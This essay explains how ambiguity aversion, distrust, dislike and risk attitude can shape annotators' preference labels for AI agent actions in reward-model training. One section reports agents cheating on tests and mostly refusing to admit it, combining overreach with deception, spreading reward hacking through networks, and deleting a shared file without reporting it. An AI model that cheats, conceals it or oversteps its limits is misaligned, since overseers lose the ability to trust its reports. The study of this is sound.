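# Ambiguity aversion when annotators judge AI behavior with unknown failure probabilities

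## Risk, ambiguity and the annotator's task

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known odds over unknown odds, even when a person believes a good outcome is equally likely under both. Economists and psychologists have studied it since the 1960s, mostly with bets on colored balls. It matters for AI because developers train many systems on the judgments of annotators, who compare pieces of AI behavior, and training pushes the system toward the behavior they prefer. Annotators seldom know how often the behavior they are judging fails. They may mark down an action because they dislike it, expect it to fail, avoid gambles in general, or avoid only gambles with unstated odds, and the mark doesn't show which reasons apply.

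Direct measurements of annotators are scarce, and most of the evidence comes from other people doing other tasks.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

A preference label records which of two AI outputs or actions an annotator preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on language models. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking the latest sources, since political positions can change. The label records that the annotator preferred the second answer. Developers collect comparisons because most people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

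Training usually has three stages. The developer first fine-tunes a language model on good answers written by people. Annotators then compare pairs of outputs, and the developer uses their labels to train a reward model that scores AI behavior. The reward model is often a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. In the last stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the original model to produce outputs that score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The reward model replaces the annotators in this stage, so any error in what it learned from their labels affects the trained system's behavior.

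To get from labels to scores, the developer needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. For two responses A and B to the same prompt, with rewards r(A) and r(B), it gives the probability that an annotator prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

When the two rewards are equal, the probability is one half. A reward difference of 1 raises it to about 73%, and a difference of 2 to about 88%. Training finds the rewards that make the observed labels most likely. If A wins 80 of 100 comparisons with B, and nothing else constrains the rewards, the best fit puts r(A) above r(B) by ln(80/20), or about 1.39. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the probabilities, which is why Liu and colleagues stress that comparisons can reveal only differences in reward.

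The formula allows for noise, since an annotator will sometimes pick the response with the lower reward. But it has no term for what the annotator believed about the chance of failure or how they felt about not knowing it. It attributes every label to a difference in reward. If annotators consistently prefer cautious actions because they don't know how reliable the agent is, the fitted rewards will be higher for those actions, as if caution were better in itself.

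This hardly matters for the question about South Africa, because an annotator can look up the president. It is harder to judge agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands or editing files. Whether an action is good often depends on consequences the annotator can only guess at.

### Known and unknown odds

Risk is uncertainty with known probabilities, as in a bet on a fair coin, while ambiguity is uncertainty with unknown or partly known probabilities. The standard illustration comes from *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961). One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black balls. A second urn holds 100 balls, each red or black, in an unknown ratio. A person chooses an urn and draws one ball.

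In the first choice, a red ball pays $100 and a black ball pays nothing. Most of the people Ellsberg asked would rather draw from the known urn. In the second choice, black pays $100 and red pays nothing, and most still want the known urn.

Each choice is reasonable on its own, but no single probability fits both. Let p be the probability the person gives to drawing red from the unknown urn. That urn holds only red and black, so the probability of black is 1 − p. Someone who prefers the known urn when red wins must think red is less likely in the unknown urn, so p < 0.5. By the same reasoning, preferring the known urn when black wins means 1 − p < 0.5, or p > 0.5, which contradicts the first result.

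Ordinary dislike of risk cannot explain the pattern. Every bet here pays either $100 or nothing, so a person who cares only about probabilities and prizes will take whichever bet has the better chance of winning, however cautious they are about money. Ellsberg was challenging the statistician Leonard Savage's theory that a rational person acts as if every event had a definite probability. In the urn choices, people seem to act on something besides probability. Ellsberg wrote that many of them, "without actually expecting the worst," give extra weight to the worse outcome.

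Ellsberg's evidence for this was informal. He asked people about hypothetical choices, without drawing balls or paying prizes. Most were economists and decision theorists at seminars, who had time to think and change their minds. Some followed Savage's theory, while others, including Savage himself, made choices that violated it. Some preferred the unknown urn, which Ellsberg thought no less reasonable.

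An observer who saw only the first urn choice would naturally conclude that the person expects few red balls in the unknown urn. Only the second choice rules that out. A preference label is like the first choice alone, because the annotator picks the safer of two actions and nobody then offers a bet that pays if the riskier action goes wrong.

### What an annotator does not know

Annotators face something closer to the unknown urn than the known one, because they usually do not know how often the same action fails elsewhere. They see one run of an agent, or two side by side, while the failure rate describes thousands of runs.

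Real failure rates differ enormously between AI agents. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat while doing ordinary tasks. An agent's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. At the other end of the range, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Knowing who made the agent narrows the range only a little. Gray Swan put Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 18.6%, though the two models' reports are dated six days apart. Cheating is only one kind of failure, and a rate from test scenarios may not hold in daily use. Still, an annotator who does not know which model produced a run could be looking at an agent that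 almost never cheats or at one that cheats in most runs.

Professional evaluators are unsure of the rates too. Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% around the 4.1% score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses an automated monitor to look for cheating in its own tests and treats the results as lower bounds, because the monitor may miss some cases. Audits can differ from each other by much more than that. An earlier audit found cheating in 3.4% of successful runs on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, while Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, reports 37.1% for 22 models tested by the security company Dreadnode. The gap may come partly from the choice of models and partly from how hard the auditors looked. The cheating rate also changed with the instructions. Across all runs, it fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the sternest warning against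 cheating, though at least one warning made four of the models cheat more.

A second gap is missing context. An annotator may see an agent's final message without the earlier commands, or one agent's work without the messages it received from others. This context can greatly change the odds of bad behavior. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, placed agents in networks of 256 and found that 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. An annotator who cannot see an agent's neighbors does not know which rate applies.

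The annotator also cannot always settle the matter by asking the agent. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it. The catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases that combined overreach with deception, and 5 in which the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. The agent did not effectively disable monitoring or erase the logs in any of them, so the evidence existed, but a person judging only the finished work would not have had it.

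The annotator is also unsure how capable the system is. A deletion is riskier when the agent is guessing than when it understands the file system, but the two cases can look identical in a transcript. Published test scores are of limited help because cheating inflates them. In the Dreadnode study, Kouremetis found that the models passed 41.5% of tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating.

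All these figures describe agents under test. They show how wide a range of failure rates an annotator could reasonably have in mind, but not which ones annotators actually have in mind.

### An agent that needs disk space

Faisal describes a Gray Swan scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

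The running example is a simpler version with invented numbers. An agent must free disk space for a user and has found some files that look disposable. It can ask the user before deleting them or delete them immediately.

| The agent's action | If the files were disposable | If someone needed them |
|---|---|---|
| Ask first | saves 0.6 hours | saves 0.6 hours |
| Delete at once | saves 1 hour | costs 4 hours |

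Asking the user before deleting the files saves the agent 0.6 hours for certain, since the user will catch any mistake. Deleting them at once saves more time if the agent is right but loses far more if it is wrong. The annotator compares a transcript of each action, and both transcripts end before anyone learns whether the files mattered.

The annotator doesn't know how often this agent misjudges files but, when asked, estimates 5% on average. The annotator may be confident that the rate is very near 5%. Or the annotator may be unsure whether the agent is nearly faultless or wrong one time in five. Theories of choice disagree about whether the spread around the average should matter for a single deletion.

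If the annotator prefers the transcript in which the agent asks, the reward model will learn to score asking above deleting, whatever the annotator's reason was.

### Four influences on one label

At least four things could have produced that label.

| Influence | What it is | How it could favor asking first |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust | A belief that the AI is likely to fail or behave badly | The annotator thinks the agent misjudges files 20% of the time, not 5% |
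| Dislike | A low value placed on an action or its outcomes, which remains when the probabilities are known | The annotator objects to agents deleting a user's files without permission, even worthless ones |
| Risk attitude | A person's liking or aversion for gambles with known probabilities | The annotator knows the rate is exactly 5% and still wants the certain 0.6 hours |
| Ambiguity attitude | A person's response to not knowing the probabilities, apart from what the person believes them to be | The annotator would accept deletion at a known 5%, but not when 5% is a guess |

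Changing what the annotator knows helps separate ambiguity aversion, pessimism, risk attitude and dislike. Suppose a trustworthy source says that the failure rate is exactly 5%. An annotator who believes it no longer faces ambiguity and has no reason to keep a more pessimistic estimate, but risk attitude and dislike can still affect the rating. Now suppose the annotator learns that these particular files are certainly junk. The deletion is no longer a gamble, so risk attitude drops out too, and an annotator who still marks it down despite the time saved dislikes the act itself. Detecting dislike of an outcome requires a different case, because someone who thinks a lost file is far worse than four lost hours will show it only when the loss is possible.

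An annotator may have great faith in the agent and still hate unknown odds, or may expect frequent failures and still enjoy a gamble. Ambiguity attitude also includes a-insensitivity, which some people show when probabilities are unknown. They respond too little to differences in likelihood, as if all odds were near fifty-fifty. If the failure rate is around 5%, an annotator with this tendency would treat failures as much more common than they are, even without being averse to ambiguity.

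Everyday language blurs two of the four, distrust and ambiguity attitude. A person who says "I don't trust that agent" may mean that it will probably delete something important, or that they are uncomfortable because nobody knows what it will do. Often the person means both and has never had a reason to separate them. In this terminology, only the pessimistic belief counts as distrust, and the discomfort belongs to ambiguity attitude. The two call for different remedies. If a pessimistic belief is accurate, the low rating carries useful information about the agent. If it is mistaken, a good track record should correct it. Discomfort with unknown odds should fade once someone measures and publishes the failure rate, even if the rate is exactly what the annotator had guessed. Neither remedy would remove a dislike of unauthorized deletion. The Bradley–Terry formula does not distinguish these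 cases, and whether a developer can do so from the labels alone is a separate problem.

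## How theories of choice treat unknown probabilities

Theories of choice differ in how they value a deletion when the annotator is only guessing that the failure rate is 5%. In the disk-space example, asking first saves a certain 0.6 hours, while deleting immediately either saves 1 hour or loses 4. At a failure rate of p, deletion saves 1 − 5p hours on average, so the two actions save the same average time when p is 8%. We assume for now that the annotator cares only about average hours.

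### A single probability

Leonard Savage's theory, which he published in 1954, is subjective expected utility. A person gives every possible state of the world s a probability P(s), gives every outcome a number u for how good it is (its utility), and picks the option f with the highest average:

V(f) = Σ P(s) × u(f(s))

With a failure rate of 5%, deletion is worth 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−4) = 0.75 hours. That is more than 0.6, so the annotator should prefer the transcript in which the agent deletes the files. Doubt about the 5% doesn't change this. If the annotator thinks the rate is equally likely to be 0% or 10%, the average is still 5% and deletion is still worth 0.75 hours.

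Savage derived the formula from axioms about consistent choice. The disputed axiom is the sure-thing principle, which says that if two options lead to the same result whenever some event happens, changing that shared result should not change which option a person prefers. Suppose the whole disk might be wiped tonight, in which case it won't matter whether the agent asked. The annotator's preference between asking and deleting should be the same whether a wipe would be harmless or disastrous. Ellsberg's urn choices violate this principle. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are physicians rational under ambiguity?*, add that the theory takes no account of how confident people are in their probabilities, so a careful measurement of 5% and a wild guess of 5% count the same.

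### A range of probabilities

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed replacing the single probability with a set of them. In their maxmin expected utility, a person works out the average utility of an option under every probability distribution P in a set C, and values the option at the lowest result:

V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

This accounts for people's choices with Ellsberg's urns. If a person thinks the share of red balls in the unknown urn could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, the worst case for a $100 bet on either red or black is a 40% chance of winning. The known urn offers a 50% chance for either color, so the person prefers it.

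Suppose the annotator thinks the agent's failure rate could be anything from 0 to 15%. The worst case gives 1 − 5 × 0.15 = 0.25 hours, which is below 0.6, so the annotator prefers the agent that asks. Even if their best guess is 5%, they give the same label as someone certain that the failure rate is 15%.

Considering only the worst case is extreme. Alpha-maxmin, a later variant, mixes the worst and best cases:

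V(f) = α × (lowest average) + (1 − α) × (highest average)

The number α, between 0 and 1, measures pessimism. When α = 1, the formula reduces to maxmin. Over the same range of failure rates, deletion is worth 0.25α + 1 × (1 − α), or 1 − 0.75α. An annotator with α = 0.8 values it at 0.40 and prefers asking, while one with α = 0.5 values it at about 0.63 and narrowly prefers deletion. Annotators prefer asking when α is above about 0.53.

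### Some rates likelier than others

In both of these models a failure rate is either in the set or out of it. The smooth model, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005, lets a person regard some rates as likelier than others:

V(f) = Σ μ_i × φ(E_i[u(f)])

Here μ_i is the probability the person gives to the i-th possible failure rate, and E_i[u(f)] is the option's average utility if that rate is correct. The function φ represents the person's attitude to ambiguity. If φ is a straight line, the formula ranks options as Savage's does. If φ is concave, each extra unit of average utility adds less than the one before, so a drop in one possible average lowers the option's value more than an equal rise would increase it, and the person is ambiguity averse.

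An annotator with φ(x) = −exp(−10x) might think rates of 0 and 10% are equally likely. Deletion saves 1 hour on average if the rate is 0, and 0.5 hours if it is 10%. Applying φ gives about −0.00005 and −0.0067, which average to −0.0034. A certain saving of about 0.57 hours has the same φ value, so this annotator values deletion at 0.57 hours and slightly prefers asking. With a gentler curve, φ(x) = −exp(−2x), the annotator would value deletion at about 0.69 hours and prefer it to asking.

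Evidence can shrink the effect. Suppose the first annotator sees 20 deletions by the agent, all harmless. That result is far less likely at a 10% failure rate, so by Bayes' rule the chance of the 10% rate falls from one half to about 11%. Deletion is now worth about 0.72, and the annotator changes the label even though their attitude to ambiguity is the same.

### Weights that depend on the source

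A different approach keeps Savage's probabilities but lets people give them distorted weights, with the distortion depending on where the uncertainty comes from. Abdellaoui, Baillon and colleagues, in *The Rich Domain of Uncertainty*, introduced a method for measuring these distortions, and Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2023), in *Source Theory*, developed the idea into a general theory. A source is a group of uncertain events that belong together, such as draws from one urn or the mistakes of one agent. For an option that yields x if event E happens and a worse outcome y otherwise, the value is

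V = w(P(E)) × u(x) + [1 − w(P(E))] × u(y)

where P(E) is the person's belief and w is the weighting function for that source. A person might take the probabilities of a fair coin at face value and still distort those of an unfamiliar agent.

One such distortion is a-insensitivity, which pulls decision weights toward fifty-fifty. A simple example is w(p) = 0.8p + 0.1 for any event that is neither impossible nor certain. The annotator believes there is a 95% chance that the files are disposable, but gives that outcome a weight of 0.86. Failure gets the remaining 0.14, nearly three times its believed probability of 5%, so deletion is worth 0.86 × 1 + 0.14 × (−4) = 0.30 hours.

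This annotator gives a believed chance of 50% a weight of exactly 50%, so they would be indifferent between the two urns and aren't ambiguity averse in Ellsberg's sense. The distortion can also work in an agent's favor. If the agent tried a repair that the annotator believed had a 5% chance of success, the annotator would treat the chance as 14% and rate the attempt too generously. An ambiguity-averse annotator would mark down both the deletion and the repair attempt.

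A-insensitivity also makes valuations respond less to improvements in the AI's reliability. If the believed failure rate falls from 5% to 1%, the average saving rises from 0.75 to 0.95 hours, but this annotator's valuation rises only from 0.30 to 0.46. Even a believed rate of one in a million would leave the valuation just under 0.50. As long as the rate remains a guess, this annotator would not prefer deletion unless the believed rate fell to zero.

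Alpha-maxmin can produce the same behavior. Gao and colleagues describe a version in which a person puts a confidence weight of 1 − ε on their belief and spreads the remaining ε over 0 and 1. For a belief of 5% and ε = 0.2, the possible failure rates run from 4% to 24%. With α = 0.5, the annotator acts on the midpoint, 14%, and again values deletion at 0.30. So the same choices can come from a distorted weight or from a wide range of possible rates.

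### Readings of one label

Distrust, dislike or risk attitude can each lead an annotator to give the same label without responding to ambiguity. The annotator may believe the failure rate is 10%, which makes deletion worth 0.50 hours. They may accept the 5% rate but count a lost file as a loss of 8 hours instead of 4, which makes deletion worth 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 hours. Or they may object to deletion without permission, whatever the result, as strongly as to losing half an hour, which lowers its value from 0.75 to 0.25 hours.

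Or annotators may simply be averse to risk. Under the utility function u(x) = 1 − exp(−x/2), each extra hour saved adds less utility than the last, and large losses reduce utility sharply. Asking has a utility of about 0.26. Deleting with a known 5% chance of failure has a utility of about 0.05, the same as saving 0.11 hours for certain.

| Reading | Assumption | Value of deletion (hours) | Preferred action | Preferred action once the rate is known to be 5% |
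|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the influences below | Failure rate of 5% | 0.75 | Delete | Delete |
| Distrust | Believed failure rate of 10% | 0.50 | Ask | Delete |
| Dislike of the outcome | A lost file costs 8 hours | 0.55 | Ask | Ask |
| Dislike of the act | Objection worth 0.5 hours | 0.25 | Ask | Ask |
| Risk aversion | u(x) = 1 − exp(−x/2) | 0.11 | Ask | Ask |
| Ambiguity aversion, maxmin | Rates from 0 to 15% | 0.25 | Ask | Delete |
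| Ambiguity aversion, alpha-maxmin | Same range, α = 0.8 | 0.40 | Ask | Delete |
| Ambiguity aversion, smooth model | Rates of 0 or 10%, φ(x) = −exp(−10x) | 0.57 | Ask | Delete |
| A-insensitivity | w(p) = 0.8p + 0.1 | 0.30 | Ask | Delete |

Eight of the nine annotators give the same label. Asking them for a score wouldn't reliably distinguish them either. For example, the annotator who objects to unauthorized deletion and the one who fears a 15% failure rate both value the deletion at 0.25 hours.

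The last column assumes that the annotator believes the published rate and takes known probabilities at face value. Even then, distrust, ambiguity aversion and a-insensitivity can't be told apart, because in all three cases the annotator switches to deletion. The influences can also combine. An annotator who is sure that the agent never fails, but has the half-hour objection, values deletion at 0.50 and still prefers asking. A developer would be wrong to read that label as a sign of distrust, since this annotator trusts the agent completely.

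### Raiffa's coin

Economists have argued since Ellsberg's paper came out over whether ambiguity aversion is a mistake or a reasonable preference. A developer has some reason to correct for it in the labels if it is a mistake, but correcting for a reasonable preference means overruling the annotators.

The decision theorist Howard Raiffa offered an early argument that ambiguity aversion is a mistake. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023) tested a version of his argument in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*. One urn holds 49 white balls and 51 red ones. A second holds 100 balls, each green or yellow, in an unknown mix. A person can bet on white, green or yellow, and an ambiguity-averse person may well choose white for its known 49% chance. But the person could instead flip a fair coin and bet on green for heads or yellow for tails. Whatever color is drawn from the second urn, the coin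 has a 50% chance of having picked it, so this bet has a known chance of winning that is slightly higher than white's.

The hedge works only if the person thinks of it and then sticks to the coin's result. But once the coin has landed heads, the person holds an ordinary bet on green with unknown odds, and may want to flip again or go back to white.

Kuzmics and colleagues gave each laboratory participant a single choice. Everyone could bet on one of three colors, and some could instead choose a bet in which a third party would flip the coin and carry out the result. Some participants first watched two videos, one explaining Raiffa's argument and the other pointing out that the odds are unknown again once the coin has landed. Among participants without the coin bet, 45% chose white if they had not seen the videos and 58% if they had. Among those with the coin bet, 37% chose white without the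 videos and 23% with them. The difference between 58% and 23% is far too large to be due to chance, though the researchers decided to test it only after seeing the data. The rise from 45% to 58% could be due to chance.

These results suggest that many people still prefer caution after thinking about it, but will accept the hedge if someone else carries it out. The 23% are harder to defend because they chose a 49% chance over a guaranteed 50%. No standard model of ambiguity aversion allows that choice, so some apparent ambiguity aversion is probably confusion.

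Kuzmics (2017) generalizes Raiffa's point in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*. People who can randomize and stick to the result always choose as if they followed Savage's theory, even if they judge every option by its worst case.

Raiffa's argument has little force for a single label. His coin flip works because bets on green and yellow win in opposite cases, but the annotator has no option that gains when the agent fails. Flipping a coin between asking and deleting only halves the exposure to the unknown failure rate. With failure rates from 0 to 15%, the coin flip's worst case is 0.43 hours, below the 0.6 hours from asking.

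Over thousands of labels, the effect of ambiguity depends on whether the transcripts share one unknown failure rate. If one agent produced them all, every deletion depends on the same rate and none offsets another. With many agents, high and low rates can balance out. Suppose the smooth-model annotator, who valued one deletion at 0.57, judges the average saving across two agents whose rates are independent. The value rises to about 0.62, enough to prefer deletion, and approaches 0.75 as the number of agents grows. For a maxmin annotator who thinks every agent might fail at 15%, adding agents does not raise the value.

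People sometimes treat a series of choices as one. Baillon, Halevy and Li (2022), in *Randomize at Your Own Risk*, offered more than 400 laboratory participants bets on chips drawn from a known and an unknown bag, with the unknown bag paying slightly more. When participants made one choice, 50% took the known bag. When they chose for both red and blue, knowing that a random draw would decide which choice counted, only 25% to 29% took the known bag both times. Taking the unknown bag twice guarantees a 50% chance of the larger prize, as Raiffa's coin does, and about half of the ambiguity-averse participants seem to have chosen accordingly. A smaller follow-up found a weaker drop. Annotators who label many deletions by one agent don't face such a pair of opposite bets, so the result doesn't show that labeling many cases would by itself make their labels neutral toward ambiguity.

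### Plans that come undone

A second charge is that ambiguity-averse people cannot plan consistently. *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) uses the example of drawing a ball from an urn of 120. Forty balls are black, and the other 80 are red or yellow in an unknown mix. An ambiguity-averse person would rather win $10 if the ball is black than if it is red, because black has a known chance of one third. The same person would rather win if the ball is red or yellow than if it is black or yellow, because red or yellow has a known chance of two thirds.

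Suppose yellow always pays $10. If the ball isn't yellow, the person is told so and then chooses whether to bet on black or on red. The best plan beforehand is to choose red, which amounts to betting on "red or yellow." But once yellow is ruled out, the chance of black is at least one third, while the chance of red could be zero. A maxmin chooser therefore switches to black and ends up with "black or yellow," the combination they had ranked lower.

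Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that every way of handling the switch has embarrassing results. People who don't foresee it may pay a fee to choose later, then choose a bet they could have had without the fee. People who do foresee it may pay not to hear whether the ball is yellow. People who stick to their original plan regardless would bet on red after paying $3 to add the prize on yellow, and on black after refusing to pay $4 for it, even though the evidence is identical and the $3 is already spent.

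One possible explanation for the choices Ellsberg described is that people apply a sensible habit in the wrong place. In ordinary life, someone offering a bet with unstated odds may have rigged it, so caution is a good response, but an experimental urn isn't rigged. An agent that hides its mistakes falls somewhere between the two, so under this explanation some caution by annotators may be reasonable.

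Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, accepts the examples but does not think they discredit ambiguity aversion. A theorist might want three things: that people judge each choice only by what can still happen, that they carry out their plans, and that they may have any attitude to ambiguity. No theory can fully satisfy all three. Savage's theory gives up the third, and Siniscalchi sees no rule of rationality that requires everyone to do the same. In this view, people who avoid information are weighing its value against the value of being held to a plan. Siniscalchi does agree that it is irrational to pay for a bet that was available without the fee.

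A single label can't reveal such a conflict because the annotator had no earlier plan to contradict, but a conflict can appear across thousands of labels. Suppose half of the agent's deletions are in folder A and half in folder B. The agent makes no mistakes in one folder and misjudges 10% of files in the other, but nobody knows which is which. The overall failure rate is then exactly 5%. Even a maxmin annotator who was asked for a general rule would let the agent delete, since that saves 0.75 hours on average whichever folder has the mistakes.

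If the same annotator sees a deletion in folder A, where the failure rate is either 0 or 10%, the worst case is worth 0.50 and the annotator prefers asking. The same happens with folder B. The smooth-model annotator, who values the deletion at 0.57, reverses in the same way. Over 1,000 cases, a system that followed these labels would save 600 hours, while the annotator's own rule would have saved about 750. The annotator would do better not knowing which folder the files were in, an example of the aversion to information that Al-Najjar and Weinstein describe. Someone who followed Savage's theory and thought either folder equally likely to be the dangerous one would choose deletion every time.

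### Choosing without grounds for a number

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, defend ambiguity aversion by asking where the single probability comes from. They imagine a health official deciding whether to add a vaccine to the standard package for newborns. The vaccine will prevent some deaths and may cause others, and nobody knows either probability. The official could satisfy Savage's axioms by making up both numbers and maximizing expected utility, but would then have to defend the decision to bereaved parents with invented figures.

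Gilboa and colleagues argue more broadly that rationality requires more than consistency. A person who is certain that smoking is harmless, and stays certain whatever the evidence, can satisfy every one of Savage's axioms. Beliefs should also be justified, and when the evidence is too thin to justify any number, the two demands conflict. People can then fall back on a default, such as common medical practice, or plan for the worst case (maxmin). Gilboa and colleagues concede that neither is ideal, since a default can entrench the status quo and maxmin violates the sure-thing principle, and they write that in such cases "there may not be any decision that is perfectly rational."

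Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) grant part of this in *Rejoinder*, acknowledging that the standard theory does not explain what makes a belief reasonable or how people should form one. Their concession does not resolve the planning problems, so each side has identified a real weakness in the other's position.

The defense is strongest for a single label. An annotator who guesses a failure rate of 6% will approve the deletion and one who guesses 10% will reject it, though both may be guessing without evidence. Asking the user first is a natural default when the annotator knows nothing about the agent. A label given for that reason is hard to call a mistake, but it is weak evidence of whether the agent is any good.

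This argument is weaker for thousands of labels, because by then someone could have checked the outcomes. If a developer follows up 1,000 deletions and finds that 50 removed a file someone needed, the failure rate is probably between 3.6% and 6.4%. Even at the worst rate in that range, deletion is worth 0.68 hours, so a maxmin annotator who accepts the range would prefer deletion. The principle that beliefs need justification now counts against ignoring the data. But annotators have to see the results for this to apply. If every transcript ends before the outcome is known, they have no more evidence about the failure rate after a thousand labels than they had at the start.

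More data may not make a bet more attractive to everyone. Bricet (2018), in *Precise versus imprecise datasets*, asked laboratory participants to bet on bags of balls that they knew only from past draws, 10 from one bag and 100 from the other. About two thirds of the answers that passed a basic consistency check fitted Savage's theory, and most of the rest favored the bag with more draws.

A-insensitivity has far fewer defenders than ambiguity aversion. Gao and colleagues report that researchers widely regard it as a limit on people's thinking, even those who accept ambiguity aversion as a matter of taste. One reason is that it makes judgments depend on how someone divides the possibilities. Suppose an agent can fail in two ways that never occur together, each with a believed chance of 5%. Under w(p) = 0.8p + 0.1, an annotator who considers them separately treats each as a 14% chance, or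 28% in all. The same annotator treats failure of either kind as an 18% chance when asked about both together. A rating form with a separate line for each kind of failure could therefore make an agent look worse than a form with one line for all of them, even though the annotator's beliefs are the same.

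## What experiments with urns and natural events show

Any of these theories can describe an annotator who rates a deletion lower because the odds are unknown, but none predicts how many people react that way or how strongly. Researchers have measured both mostly by offering people bets, some with known odds and some without, on balls in urns or on natural events such as stock prices and the weather.

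### How common ambiguity aversion is

Slightly more than half of people are ambiguity averse when a bet offers roughly even odds of winning a prize. *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2022) reports this average from Oechssler and Roomets' survey of 39 experiments.

A choice between two urns doesn't show how strong a person's preference is, and people with no preference still have to pick one. Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015), in *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception*, measured the strength of the preference as well as its direction. Each of 501 people, whose average age was 24.5, got one kind of bet on a chip drawn from an opaque bag. The unknown bag held 100 chips in a mix that neither the participants nor the experimenters knew. Participants picked their winning color before they heard the rules, so nobody could rig the bag against them. They first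 chose between this bag and one with matching known odds. They then compared the unknown bag with nine known bags whose odds rose in steps, which showed what known chance they found as good as the unknown one.

In the classic version, which offered an even chance of winning €20, 44 of 72 people took the known bag. But only 26 had a preference strong enough to show up in the nine comparisons, and 22 of those took the known bag. Of the other 46, 22 took the known bag and 24 took the unknown one. The majority for known odds therefore came entirely from about a third of the participants.

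Their aversion was also fairly mild. The median person among the 26 valued the unknown even chance like a known chance of 43%, and the median for all participants was 48%. Some earlier experiments found much larger effects. According to Kocher and colleagues, a survey by Trautmann and van de Kuilen includes studies in which people treated an unknown even chance like a known 30%. Kocher and colleagues think their own design removed some of the bias in earlier measurements.

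Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve (2012), in *How much ambiguity aversion?*, also found less ambiguity aversion than they expected. They used decks with a known share of red cards and an unknown mix of black and white, and varied the share of red until people were indifferent between bets. The theory that people treat black and white as equally likely best predicted the choices, and ambiguity aversion appeared only as a secondary effect.

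Participants in these experiments were mostly recruited for laboratory studies, but *The Distribution and Relevance of Ambiguity Attitudes* (von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann, 2025) studied 2,177 people from a representative panel in the Netherlands, with an average age of 57. Participants chose between a bet that paid €20 if a certain event happened, such as the Amsterdam stock index rising more than 10% in six months, and a known chance of winning the same prize. A person with the median attitude who thought a stock market event had a 50% chance of happening would treat a bet on it like a known chance of about 47%.

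A difference of three percentage points can shift choices substantially, because a choice records only which option someone picked, not how strongly they preferred it. Allowing for a typical amount of error, von Gaudecker and colleagues calculate that this person would pick the unknown bet only 36% of the time. If annotators split 64 to 36 for that reason, the Bradley–Terry formula would convert the split to a reward difference of about 0.58.

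### The fourfold pattern

Ellsberg's urns offer a moderate chance of winning, and people react differently to ambiguity when the odds are long or they could lose. *Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses* (Baillon and Bleichrodt, 2015) reports a fourfold pattern in two experiments with bets on stock indices. People avoided ambiguity when a gain was likely or a loss was unlikely, and sought it when a gain was unlikely or a loss was likely. Theories that assume the same attitude in all four cases fitted most of the behavior badly.

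A-insensitivity can produce this pattern because it makes rare prizes and losses seem more likely, and likely ones seem less likely.

Kocher and colleagues tested all four cases with the same kind of bag:

| Bet | Took the unknown bag, everyone | Took the unknown bag, excluding neutral people | Known chance that non-neutral people found equivalent (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of winning €20 | 39% | 15% | 43% |
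| 10% chance of winning €20 | 58% | 71% | 15% |
| 50% chance of losing €20 | 48% | 65% | 43% |
| 10% chance of losing €20 | 63% | 28% | 15% |

The third column fits the fourfold pattern in every row, though each figure comes from only 17 to 26 people. The second column doesn't, because 63% of all participants preferred the unknown bag when the bet carried a small chance of losing €20, and the pattern predicts that they would avoid it.

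Leaving out the neutral group changes the result more than it should. Only 7 of the 25 other people chose the unknown bag, but 39 of the 48 neutral people did. A truly indifferent group would rarely lean so far one way, so many of the 48 probably had a mild preference for the unknown bag that the nine comparisons were too coarse to detect. When losses were rare, a minority clearly disliked the ambiguity, while a larger group seems to have liked it slightly.

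### A rare failure and a frequent one

An annotator could see the disk-space deletion as a 95% chance of gaining an hour or as a 5% chance of losing four hours. The first is a likely gain and the second an unlikely loss, so the fourfold pattern predicts ambiguity aversion either way. If a system fails nine times in ten, success is an unlikely gain and failure a likely loss, so the pattern predicts ambiguity seeking either way. Annotators who fit the pattern would judge reliable agents more harshly, and unreliable agents more leniently, than if they knew the odds.

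The non-neutral people in the table treated an unknown 10% chance like a known 15%. Suppose annotators do the same and believe that an agent misjudges files 10% of the time. Deletion saves 0.50 hours on average, but they value it at 0.25 hours. Suppose another agent attempts a repair that works one time in ten, saving 4 hours when it works and wasting half an hour when it doesn't. The attempt loses 0.05 hours on average, but these annotators treat the chance of success as 15%, value the attempt at about 0.18 hours, and approve of it.

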